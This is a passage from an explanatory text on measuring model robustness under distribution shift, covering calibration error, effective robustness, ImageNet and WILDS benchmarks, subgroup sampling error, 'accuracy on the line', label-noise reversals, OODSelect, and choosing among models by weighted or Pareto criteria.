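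Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. The tester sorts *n* predictions into *B* bins by confidence, and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n} \, \big| \text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b) \big|$$

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions. On 600 of them its average confidence is 95% and 90% are right, and on the other 400 its average confidence is 65% and 70% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 percentage points. Overall, average confidence is 83% and accuracy is 82%, so comparing only these two figures would miss most of the miscalibration. A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. If two labels are equally common, a model that gives each a probability of 50% on every input has an ECE of zero. Good calibration on familiar data also doesn't guarantee good calibration elsewhere, as with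 the two retinal networks that differed only on the new camera.

Comparing models by their accuracy under a shift has a drawback that Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate with two models. One scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better under the shift, but only because it was much better to begin with. Their measure, effective robustness, is the accuracy above what the standard score predicts:

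$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

For a given standard accuracy, the function β gives the shifted accuracy that ordinary models usually reach. It is estimated by fitting a curve to the results of many ordinary models. Relative robustness is the change in a model's shifted accuracy when a developer applies a robustness method to it.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs et al., 2019) provides a β for ImageNetV2, a new version of the ImageNet test set. Shifted accuracy was about 1.11 times standard accuracy minus 20.2 points. Suppose a model scores 84% on ImageNet and 73% on ImageNetV2, and a robustness method changes these scores to 80% and 71%. The line predicts ImageNetV2 accuracy of 73.0% for the original model and 68.6% for the new one. Effective robustness therefore rises from zero to 2.4 points,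 but relative robustness is −2 points, and the new model is less accurate on both test sets.

Adversarially trained networks showed this pattern when Taori and colleagues tested them on video. The test scores a network on the frame it classifies worst in a set of neighbouring frames that look alike to a person. On one of the two video collections, the networks' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points and their relative robustness −8.5 points. Recht and colleagues also used a new CIFAR-10 test set to evaluate a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method. It fell almost exactly on the line for ordinary networks, so its robustness to tiny pixel changes brought no benefit on new photographs.

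### Building the main test sets

Taori and colleagues call a shift synthetic if someone altered existing images to create it, and natural if the images are unmodified. Synthetic shifts are easy to create and precisely defined, but in their tests, robustness to synthetic shifts at most weakly predicted robustness to natural ones.

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C, a synthetic test set, by applying 15 programmed corruptions to the ImageNet validation images at five severities each. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression, and they vary within each severity, so every fog cloud is different. Developers are not supposed to train on them, because the test is meant to measure how a model handles corruptions absent from its training data. A companion set, ImageNet-P, is contrastive. It contains short sequences, usually of more than 30 frames,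 in which an image gradually tilts, brightens or slides sideways. The score is the flip probability, which is the share of neighbouring frame pairs where the model's prediction changes.

Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 to test whether a decade of tuning on the same test images had inflated ImageNet scores, so they tried to avoid any distribution shift from the original. They returned to Flickr for images uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and gave the paid workers who checked the labels the original instructions. Workers viewed the images in grids of 48 and marked those that showed a given object, with at least ten workers seeing each image. For each of the 1,000 classes, the researchers then chose ten images that workers had selected about as often as the originals.

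Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points. With 10,000 images, the drop was too large to be due to chance. Over-tuning was an unlikely cause because later networks, which had more chances to benefit from it, lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones. The most likely explanation was that the new images were a little harder. The researchers tested this by choosing images from the same pool in three ways.

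| Rule for choosing images | Share of workers who selected an image, average | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images' selection rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected it | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same source, yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between them. That gap is as large as the accuracy range across almost all the networks Recht and colleagues tested. A model's accuracy under shift therefore means little without other models' scores on the same images.

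ObjectNet, a crowdsourced set of objects in unusual settings, shares only 113 classes with ImageNet, so a fair comparison uses only the ImageNet images of those classes. D'Amour and colleagues found that pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of all ImageNet images but on 24.5% of those in the shared classes, which makes their 51% disagreement on ObjectNet somewhat less striking. Critics have also found doubtful labels in ObjectNet, but a substantial drop in accuracy remained after they accounted for these labels.

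ImageNet-A is a test set of labelled photographs from the web, chosen because a ResNet-50 network misclassified them. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored little better than chance on it, while scores rose steeply for more accurate networks. A small gain in ordinary accuracy can therefore look like a large gain in robustness.

Each example in *WILDS* has a recorded domain, such as a hospital, so a tester can hold out whole domains for a shifted test or score them separately for a stratified one. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) covers tabular data, which are common in medical diagnosis and credit scoring but which earlier shift benchmarks had mostly neglected. One exception was Shifts 2.0, where two of the five tasks used tables. Tabular data have no obvious equivalent of blurring an image, so a realistic shift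 usually has to come from a different population, place or period.

Many of the well-known scores on the image sets are now old. The best network in the ImageNetV2 experiment dates from 2018 and scored 82.9% on ImageNet and 72.2% on the new images. BiT's result on ObjectNet is from 2020. By July 2026, the best ordinary ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison scored 91.0%. If the 2019 linear fit between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 scores still held, that model would score about 81% on ImageNetV2, a drop of ten points, but this extrapolates well beyond the networks used for the fit. Neither the 2018 score nor this estimate shows how well the strongest models of 2026 handle these shifts.

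### Small groups and chance

The groups that matter most in a stratified test are often the smallest. If a model's true accuracy on a group is *p* and the test set contains *n* members of that group, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 80% measured on 56 examples has a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval of about ±10 points. On the 10,000 images of ImageNetV2, the interval at the same accuracy is ±0.8 points. The groups in the skin-condition test ranged from 109 to 2,619 images, which at 80% accuracy would give intervals of about ±7.5 and ±1.5 points.

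Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many examples. At 80% accuracy, an interval of ±1 point needs about 6,100 members of the group. If the group is 1% of the population, a random sample would need over 600,000 people to include that many. Collecting extra examples from the group itself requires far less data.

Two models are easier to compare when tested on the same examples, because only the examples that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. The comparison can still mislead when the group of examples is small. Suppose that, out of 56 images, only the first model is right on eight and only the second is right on two. Their accuracies differ by 11 points, but two equally good models would split ten disagreements at least that unevenly about 11% of the time.

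Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy numbers. If a model is 80% accurate on each of ten groups, and each group has 56 test examples, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 72% on average, so the model will appear to have a weak group when it has none. Measured calibration error is too high on average in small samples, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy add to the total whether the model appears overconfident or underconfident.

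To estimate how much variation group size alone would produce, D'Amour and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the skin-type labels among the test images and recalculated how much the ten copies' accuracies varied within each group. For the group of 109 images, chance could explain the variation they had measured (*p* = 0.42), but this doesn't prove that the copies treat that skin type alike.

### When the training data are much of the web

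Whether data are out-of-distribution depends on what the model trained on. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, a tester can inspect the training images and see that few of them show falling snow. Nobody can do the same for a model trained on billions of web pages, especially when its developer has not published the data. The web contains images of snow, sketches and hospital X-rays, so any of these may be in the training data. A benchmark's own questions and answers may be there too, so a high score could come from memorization.

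Effective robustness is harder to interpret when the models being compared were trained on different data. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web, loses much less accuracy under many natural shifts than ImageNet-trained networks with the same ImageNet accuracy. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) measures this advantage as the gap between CLIP's accuracy on shifted images and the accuracy predicted by the trend among ImageNet-trained models. But ImageNet is the training distribution for those models and only a test set for CLIP. A large gap can mean that CLIP handles images unlike its training data well, or that the shifted images resemble its training data at least as much as ImageNet's do.

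Distribution shift is harder to measure in text because no one knows the true distribution of written language, and two collections can differ in topic, style, length or vocabulary. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, point out that researchers testing language models had mostly assumed a shift between two datasets instead of measuring it. Language models also learn in stages, so a prompt may be common in the web text used for pretraining but rare in the examples used to teach the model to follow instructions. Seegmiller and Preum define shift relative to the instruction examples, a set small enough to examine.

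### Shifts in what users ask

Seegmiller and Preum used WildChat, a collection of about a million prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for free access. They kept the English prompts and divided them by date, location and type of user. They treated each IP address as a user and grouped users by how early they appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day.

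The researchers then built 192 pairs of training and test sets with a shift between them. In one pair, the training prompts come from Tokyo and the test prompts from California. They fine-tuned three base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on the training prompts and the answers OpenAI's models gave to them. For each pair, they also trained a second model, the oracle, on prompts from the same source as the test prompts. Both models answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer or declared a tie.

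They used four statistics to measure the shift itself. MAUVE, which compares how two sets of texts are spread over a numerical map of meaning, best separated real shifts from chance. It is close to 1 for similar sets and close to 0 for very different ones, and random samples of WildChat averaged 0.96. The table gives averages over the three base models. The percentages are results for the model trained on shifted data and add up to slightly less than 100 in each row.

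| Shift between training and test | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later dates | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Different type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Different location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The average loss rate, meaning the share of comparisons lost to a model trained on matching data, is 73%. Seegmiller and Preum describe this as a large drop in performance, but it is not a drop in accuracy, and the losing answer may still have been good.

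In the tests over time, the disadvantage was modest, but both it and the measured shift tended to increase as the gap between training and test grew. The other two rows are harder to interpret. Prompts from different user types were more alike than prompts from different dates, but the loss rate was twice as high. One possible reason is that the oracle and the other model shared much of their training data in the tests over time, because the oracle trained on all the months up to the test, including those the other model had used. In the tests by user type and location, they trained on separate sets. Some heavy users also sent the same template repeatedly, so an oracle may have trained on near copies of its test prompts.

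Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts to see how they differed. Later prompts were longer and gave more detailed instructions, and prompts from different places differed in culture and language. One of their examples from Paris is in French despite the restriction to English, so some of the geographical shift may be a change of language.

The study is good evidence that prompts vary widely between places and periods, and that small models benefit from fine-tuning on prompts like those they will receive. It is weaker evidence about the largest models of 2026, which are many times bigger and train on far more varied instructions. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, differed little between the shifted prompts and random samples. The researchers suspect that pretraining had already made both kinds familiar to the models, yet the fine-tuned models performed worse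 than their oracles.

### Checking the tests against known shortcuts

Developers often test a question-answering model on datasets other than the one it trained on, assuming that a model which relies on shortcuts will do badly there. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on ten models that find answers within a given passage, including several of the most downloaded. All ten had trained on SQuAD, a standard collection of questions and passages.

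Earlier researchers had documented several shortcuts that question-answering models use, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question or a phrase of typical length. For each of five shortcuts, Štefánik and colleagues divided SQuAD's validation questions into those that the shortcut would answer correctly and those that it wouldn't. They then measured how much less accurate each model was on the second group than on the first, which is a stratified test on in-distribution data. The average drop ranged from 3.6% for the model least reliant on the shortcuts to 7.2% for the most reliant.

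The researchers ranked the models by this drop and by their accuracy on each test set, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. τ is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also trained a new model on each dataset and measured its reliance on the same shortcuts. The paper gives two slightly different values of τ for TriviaQA and AdversarialQA, and the table shows the lower ones.

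| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Average drop for a model trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Ranking the models by ordinary SQuAD accuracy would have helped a developer avoid shortcuts more than ranking them by SearchQA or NaturalQuestions scores. Ten models form 45 pairs, so a τ of 0.09 means the two rankings agree on only 24 or 25 of them. TriviaQA's lead over SQuAD is much less certain because it comes from two or three pairs.

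Even a test set with a high τ could rank the wrong model first. The model that scored best on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions had an average drop of 4.7%, compared with 3.6% for the least reliant model. All the models scored much lower on the other datasets than on SQuAD. The least reliant model answered 89% of SQuAD's questions exactly right, but between 36% and 62% of those in the other five sets.

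Part of the explanation is that the datasets share shortcuts. Training on TriviaQA or SearchQA produced a model about five times as reliant on these shortcuts as training on SQuAD did, so a model could score higher on those two datasets by using them. Some of that difference may have other causes. The researchers tested the model trained on TriviaQA on SQuAD, which is itself a distribution shift, and questions that no shortcut can answer may be harder.

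Shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, since training on TriviaQA encouraged them, yet TriviaQA was the best test for them. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that format matters more. SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections and NaturalQuestions' passages contain internal references, so scores on these two sets may mostly reflect how well a model handles unfamiliar formatting.

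## Whether higher accuracy predicts better robustness

If models that score higher on ID data also score higher almost everywhere else, a developer could ignore robustness terms and train only for accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed comparison supports this approach, since no specialised method beat ERM by more than a point on average. The main evidence, however, is a regularity that researchers call accuracy on the line.

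### A straight line through thousands of models

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. They plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data from its training distribution against its accuracy on data from a second distribution.

Both axes used the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy, written Φ⁻¹, is the point on a standard normal distribution that has that share of the distribution below it. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% has a probit of 1, and 97.7% has a probit of 2. The step from 84.1% to 97.7% therefore counts as much as the step from 50% to 84.1%, which reflects how hard it is to remove the last few errors. On this scale, the models fell close to a straight line:

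$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b$$

The table shows how close the models are to the line. *R*² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, and it equals 1 if every model is exactly on the line.

| Training data | Shifted data | Models | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set of the same kind | 1,060 | 0.997 |
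| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

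The satellite result especially supports the view that higher accuracy predicts better robustness, because its OOD score is the accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world, and even that score rose with ID accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, regularisation or training time, or training it on anything from 1% to 80% of the data, moved it along the line but not off it. Miller and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adversarial training, data augmentation and DRO did not improve on the ERM trend for ImageNetV2, ObjectNet or the satellite images. Where such a line holds, the model with the highest ID accuracy is also the best model for the new data.

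### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theoretical model with two equally common labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. The input's *d* features follow a normal distribution with mean *yμ* and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights *θ* has a probit accuracy of exactly *θ*·*μ*/(σ‖*θ*‖).

Suppose that a shift changes the mean to *αμ* + *β*Δ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and changes the standard deviation to *γ*σ. The new probit accuracy is

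$$\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|} \;+\; \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The first term is the old probit accuracy multiplied by *α*/*γ*. The second depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with Δ. This alignment is typically about 1/√*d*, which is close to zero when there are thousands of features. All linear classifiers therefore lie near one line with slope *α*/*γ*. In simulations, some nonlinear classifiers followed the same line.

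The argument holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. An attacker who knows the models can choose a direction that breaks the linear relationship. A reversed background also violates this condition, because the models learned to depend on the background during training.

### What a close fit leaves out

*R*² measures how close the models are to the line, so it can be high even when every model loses a lot of accuracy under shift. If every model were exactly on a line with *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, *R*² would be 1, but a model with 97.7% ID accuracy would score 84.1% on the shifted data and one with 84.1% would score 50%. On ImageNetV2, where *R*² was 0.996, Recht and colleagues had found accuracy losses of 11 to 14 points.

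A line fitted to very different models is also a poor guide to choosing between similar ones. Suppose OOD accuracies scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 1 point. *R*² is then 100/101, or 0.99, among models whose predicted OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, but only 0.01/1.01, or 0.01, among models whose predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1 points. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of ResNet-50 resembled the second group because their ImageNet scores were nearly equal.

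### Exceptions in the original study

Miller and colleagues also looked for shifts where accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data did not follow a clear linear trend. In one, they added independent random noise of equal strength to every pixel of CIFAR-10 images, and *R*² was only 0.44. Their theoretical model suggests that the trend weakened because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually vary together, so independent noise changes the pattern of variation as well as its size. When they added noise with the same pattern of variation as the images, *R*² rose to 0.93.

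Camelyon17, the dataset of tissue slides from different hospitals, was a more worrying exception. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation, and strong data augmentation reduced the spread without removing it.

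Pretraining had mixed effects elsewhere. Fine-tuned ImageNet models stayed on the ordinary line for CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images but followed a different line for the wildlife photographs. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 images without fine-tuning lost some accuracy on the new test set, but less than the ordinary line predicted.

Miller and colleagues say developers should not work only on in-distribution (ID) accuracy, because some shifts show no linear trend between ID and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and better pretraining data can sometimes raise a model's OOD accuracy above the trend. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases in which the two accuracies move in opposite directions.

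### Memorised label errors

Wrong labels in the training data can produce such a reversal. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) first showed this on Colored MNIST, the digit task with misleading colours. They trained small networks to fit every training label, right or wrong, and tested them on correctly labelled digits whose colours were less closely tied to the label. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few training labels were wrong, but lower OOD accuracy when many were.

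The researchers then fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world helped to predict the label. They corrupted labels with probability 0.5. ID and OOD accuracy were negatively correlated among networks that fitted all the corrupted labels, but positively correlated among networks that fitted clean labels perfectly.

Features relevant to the task cannot account for a wrong label, so to memorise one, the model has to give weight to irrelevant features that happen to distinguish that example. The effects of many such features largely cancel out in distribution, but a shift can push them all in the same direction.

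Suppose relevant features contribute 0.45 towards the right label in model 1 and 1.0 in model 2. Model 1 gives a weight of 0.05 to each of 36 irrelevant features, and model 2 gives the same weight to each of 100. If these features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, they add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 × √36 = 0.3 in model 1 and 0.05 × √100 = 0.5 in model 2. The ID accuracies are Φ(0.45/0.3) = 93.3% and Φ(1.0/0.5) = 97.7%.

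If every irrelevant feature now falls by 0.25, the combined effect lowers all of model 1's scores by 0.45 and all of model 2's by 1.25. This causes more errors only on inputs with a positive label. With equal numbers of positive and negative inputs, accuracy falls to 75% for model 1 and 65% for model 2. Model 2 was more accurate in distribution but is now less accurate, because the noise grows with the square root of the number of irrelevant features, while the drop in scores grows with the number itself.

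More training data does not always improve OOD accuracy. A larger training set helps the model estimate the relevant features, but it also contains more wrong labels for the model to memorise. In a simulation where only one of 300 features was relevant, Sanyal and colleagues found that more data always raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy when some labels were wrong.

Early stopping stops this process before the network has fitted all the wrong labels, so the network is less likely to use irrelevant features. Among networks trained on satellite images that had not fitted every corrupted label, the correlation was positive again, though weaker than with clean labels. That group also included narrower and more strongly regularised networks, so the result cannot be attributed to early stopping alone. Sanyal and colleagues suspect that any training on wrong labels does some of the same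 damage.

These experiments show that a reversal can happen, but they give little evidence of how often it does. A 50% chance of corruption is extreme, and both data sets had a deliberately added spurious correlation. The reversal did not appear without that correlation.

### Searching for examples on which better models do worse

A line fitted to results on a whole test set can also hide the opposite trend in part of that set. Suppose three models have the following results on ten images from a new setting.

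| | ID accuracy | Right on first six | Right on last four | Right on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 80% | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Model 3 | 90% | 6 | 1 | 7 |

Over all ten images, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy. On the last four it falls from 75% to 25%.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to search for such subsets in real data. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each task and recorded which OOD examples each model got right. The search gives every OOD example *j* a weight *s<sub>j</sub>* between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to solve

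$$\min_{s} \; \mathrm{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\, \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}^{\,s}\big) + \lambda \Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The first term is the correlation, across models, between ID accuracy and accuracy on the weighted OOD examples, with both accuracies on the probit scale. The second term keeps the subset close to a chosen size *S*, and the models do not change.

The researchers treated correlations between −0.3 and 0.3 as weak and looked for the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or below. The table compares that subset with the whole OOD set and with an equal number of the hardest examples, those that the most models got wrong. The last column uses the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to outliers because it depends only on the order of the models.

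| OOD data | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, all examples | Chosen subset | Hardest examples | Chosen subset, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 | 0.85 | −0.46 | 0.84 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 25,000 of 52,823 | 0.98 | −0.96 | 0.98 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 | 0.99 | −0.54 | 0.92 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
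| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 1,500 of 6,122 | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| VLCS (objects) | 800 of 2,656 | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| PACS (sketches) | 250 of 3,929 | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Random subsets of the same sizes had correlations between 0.79 and 0.99.

The results are strongest for the abusive comments and the chest X-rays. On a smaller set of 30,000 X-rays, 42% of the total, the correlation was −0.99, compared with 0.26 for the 30,000 hardest. The evidence is much weaker for some other data sets. For Terra Incognita and VLCS, the chosen subsets in the table differ from the hardest examples by little more than the margin of error, although smaller subsets of Terra Incognita show a clearer difference. For PACS and hospital 5, the rank correlation is positive, so the reversal may depend on a few unusual models.

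In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Those percentages match the sizes of the largest reversed subsets. But a correlation of −0.3 or −0.46 means only that models with higher in-distribution accuracy tend to do somewhat worse on those subsets, so the best average model need not be the worst there.

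### Whether the search creates the result

A search through tens of thousands of examples might find a reversal just by picking examples that the better models happened to get wrong. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to find the subset, 20% to choose settings, and the remaining 20% to calculate the reported correlations. Accidental mistakes by the first group of models would not recur in the last group.

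Models of similar design might still share quirks, so the researchers repeated the test using different families of network for the search and the final test, such as ResNets for one and vision transformers for the other. The correlations weakened, but the conclusions stayed the same. They also ran separate searches for subsets of different sizes, and the results overlapped more than chance would explain.

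These checks are good evidence that the reversals are a stable property of the examples for models trained on the same data. They are weaker evidence of how many examples better models do worse on. If the ten images in the earlier example came with ten more that every model gets right, the search could add those ten to the last four. Accuracy on the resulting 14 images would still fall as ID accuracy rose, from 93% to 86% to 79%. The subset would then contain 70% of the 20 images, although better models do worse on only 20% of them. The 55,000 X-rays could likewise include many on which better models do no worse.

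The checks also don't identify a cause. Wrong labels would also produce a negative correlation, because a better model is more likely to be marked wrong on a mislabeled X-ray. The comparison with the hardest examples partly addresses this. The correlation was −0.40 on the 5,000 hardest X-rays, so difficulty or wrong labels may contribute, but it was −0.98 on the 5,000 that OODSelect chose.

Salaudeen and colleagues found that the X-ray subset differed from the full set in patients' sex and race, the presence of support devices and some medical conditions. They report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. These conditions were only modestly more common in the subset, where 68% of X-rays were labelled with them, compared with 61% of all the X-rays. For Terra Incognita, the chosen images included partly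 hidden bobcats and infrared photographs, while the excluded ones showed animals in daylight in the centre of the frame.

The reversed subsets are also specific to the training data. Vision-language models not trained on the task had positive correlations on these subsets, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. The researchers warn against reading this as robustness, because the ID and OOD images may both be unlike such a model's training data, or may both have been in it.

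### Benchmarks without a harmful shift

A benchmark can show accuracy on the line simply because none of its shifts weakens a shortcut enough for models that use it to fall behind. In the cow example with the weak cue, the animal's appearance is right 85% of the time and the background 95%. If the background is right 90% of the time in a new region, the model that follows it scores 90% and the animal-only model still scores 85%, so higher ID accuracy predicts higher OOD accuracy and the shortcut looks harmless. The animal-only model does better only if the background's reliability falls below 85%.

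Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, presented at ICLR 2026, that most leading benchmarks have this problem. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition, that the spurious correlation reverses or becomes weak enough in the new data. Most of the popular datasets the researchers audited still showed accuracy on the line. They recommend building tests around natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt existing correlations.

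Colored MNIST meets the condition, because standard methods fail in its reversed environment. Salaudeen and Koyejo found that adding an environment where colour agreed with the label 70% of the time did not close the gap between environments, but that adding one with mostly reversed colours nearly closed it.

This argument weakens the case for accuracy alone, since a benchmark with no harmful shift cannot show that ERM withstands one. But a benchmark can produce a line without being faulty. Harmful shifts may be uncommon in the settings it represents, and it would then give a fair estimate of average performance there. Some researchers hold that a correlation is not spurious if it persists in the new data as a whole. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that it can still harm part of the population. For instance, a link between gender and occupation may hold in both the training and the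 test data and still cause errors for people who don't fit it.

### When accuracy is an adequate proxy

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is a reasonable way to rank models when their scores differ by several points, the models were trained on the same reliably labelled data, and the new data were collected in a similar way. A developer who wants good average accuracy on next year's satellite images has little reason to use another measure. Miller and colleagues add that a linear relationship between ID and out-of-distribution accuracy under one shift makes such a relationship more likely under similar shifts, so a developer can check whether it held for past shifts of the same kind.

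Accuracy is a poor proxy for robustness when the candidate models are nearly tied, when they have memorised many wrong labels, or when an attacker chooses the inputs. It is also unsafe to rely on when a known shortcut may stop working, or when failure on a particular group would do serious harm. In those cases the developer needs labelled examples from the new setting or the group itself. OODSelect is not an easy substitute, because it needs labelled OOD data and hundreds of trained models. For VLCS, the correlation settled only after about 1,010 models.

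## Choosing how much robustness to ask for, and which model to keep

A developer who has trained several models, with different robustness terms or different strengths of the same term, has to choose one to keep. The developer must decide how much average accuracy to give up for better performance on rare or shifted inputs, and which data to compare the models on. The choice of comparison data can affect the error under shift as much as the choice of training method.

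### Combining average and worst-group accuracy

The simplest way to combine two goals is a weighted sum, here with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\text{acc}_{\text{average}} + \lambda\,\text{acc}_{\text{worst group}}$$

Model A from the first section, with an average accuracy of 95.05% and 20% on rare cases, scores 95.05 − 75.05λ. Model B, with 95% accuracy on both groups, scores 95 at every λ, so it scores higher than A once λ exceeds about 0.0007. If B's accuracy were only 93% on both groups, λ would have to exceed about 0.027 for B to score higher.

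These weights are easier to judge as population shares. When rare cases are the worst group, the weighted sum equals average accuracy in a population where rare cases make up 5% + 95% × λ. A λ of 0.027 corresponds to a rare share of about 7.6%. A developer who expects rare cases to make up half the population should set λ to about 0.47. If the rare share will stay at 5% but a mistake on a rare case does ten times as much harm as one on a common case, λ should be about 0.31.

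The developer can instead set a constraint, and keep the model with the best average among those that reach a minimum accuracy *c* on every group:

$$\max_{h} \; \text{acc}_{\text{average}}(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{acc}_g(h) \ge c \;\text{ for every group } g$$

With *c* = 90%, this selects B whether it scores 95% or 93%. A constraint makes sense when nobody should use a model that falls below a certain level, but it is possible that no model will meet it. It also depends on a noisy measurement. A model whose true accuracy on a group is 80% will get at least 50 of 56 validation examples right about 5% of the time. To keep the risk of accepting such a model to about 5%, the developer would have to require a measured accuracy of about 89%.

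A developer who isn't ready to fix a weight or a minimum can first find the Pareto front, which contains the results of all Pareto optimal solutions. A solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one (Akhter, Fährmann and colleagues, 2024, *Common pitfalls to avoid while using multiobjective optimization in machine learning*). In the table below, B is the 93% version and C is a third model.

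| | Common cases | Rare cases | Average, 95/5 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 20% | 95.05% |
| Model B | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Model C | 94% | 80% | 93.3% |

All three are on the front for average and worst-group accuracy. A model with 92% on common cases and 75% on rare ones would not be, because B and C are both more accurate on average and in the worst group. Limiting the choice to the front removes models that nobody should want, but the developer still has to choose among the rest.

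### Models that no weight selects

No value of λ gives C the highest score. Its score is 93.3 − 13.3λ, which is higher than B's only when λ is below about 0.023 and higher than A's only when λ is above about 0.028. But a developer who requires at least 75% accuracy on every group should choose C, because its average is 0.3 points higher than B's.

On a graph of average against worst-group accuracy, each model is a point and each λ corresponds to a set of parallel lines. The weighted sum selects the point on the outermost line. C lies just inside the straight line from A to B, so for any λ either A or B is on a line further out, and C is never selected. *ParetoChat* (2026), which presents an interface for problems with several goals, calls such points unsupported.

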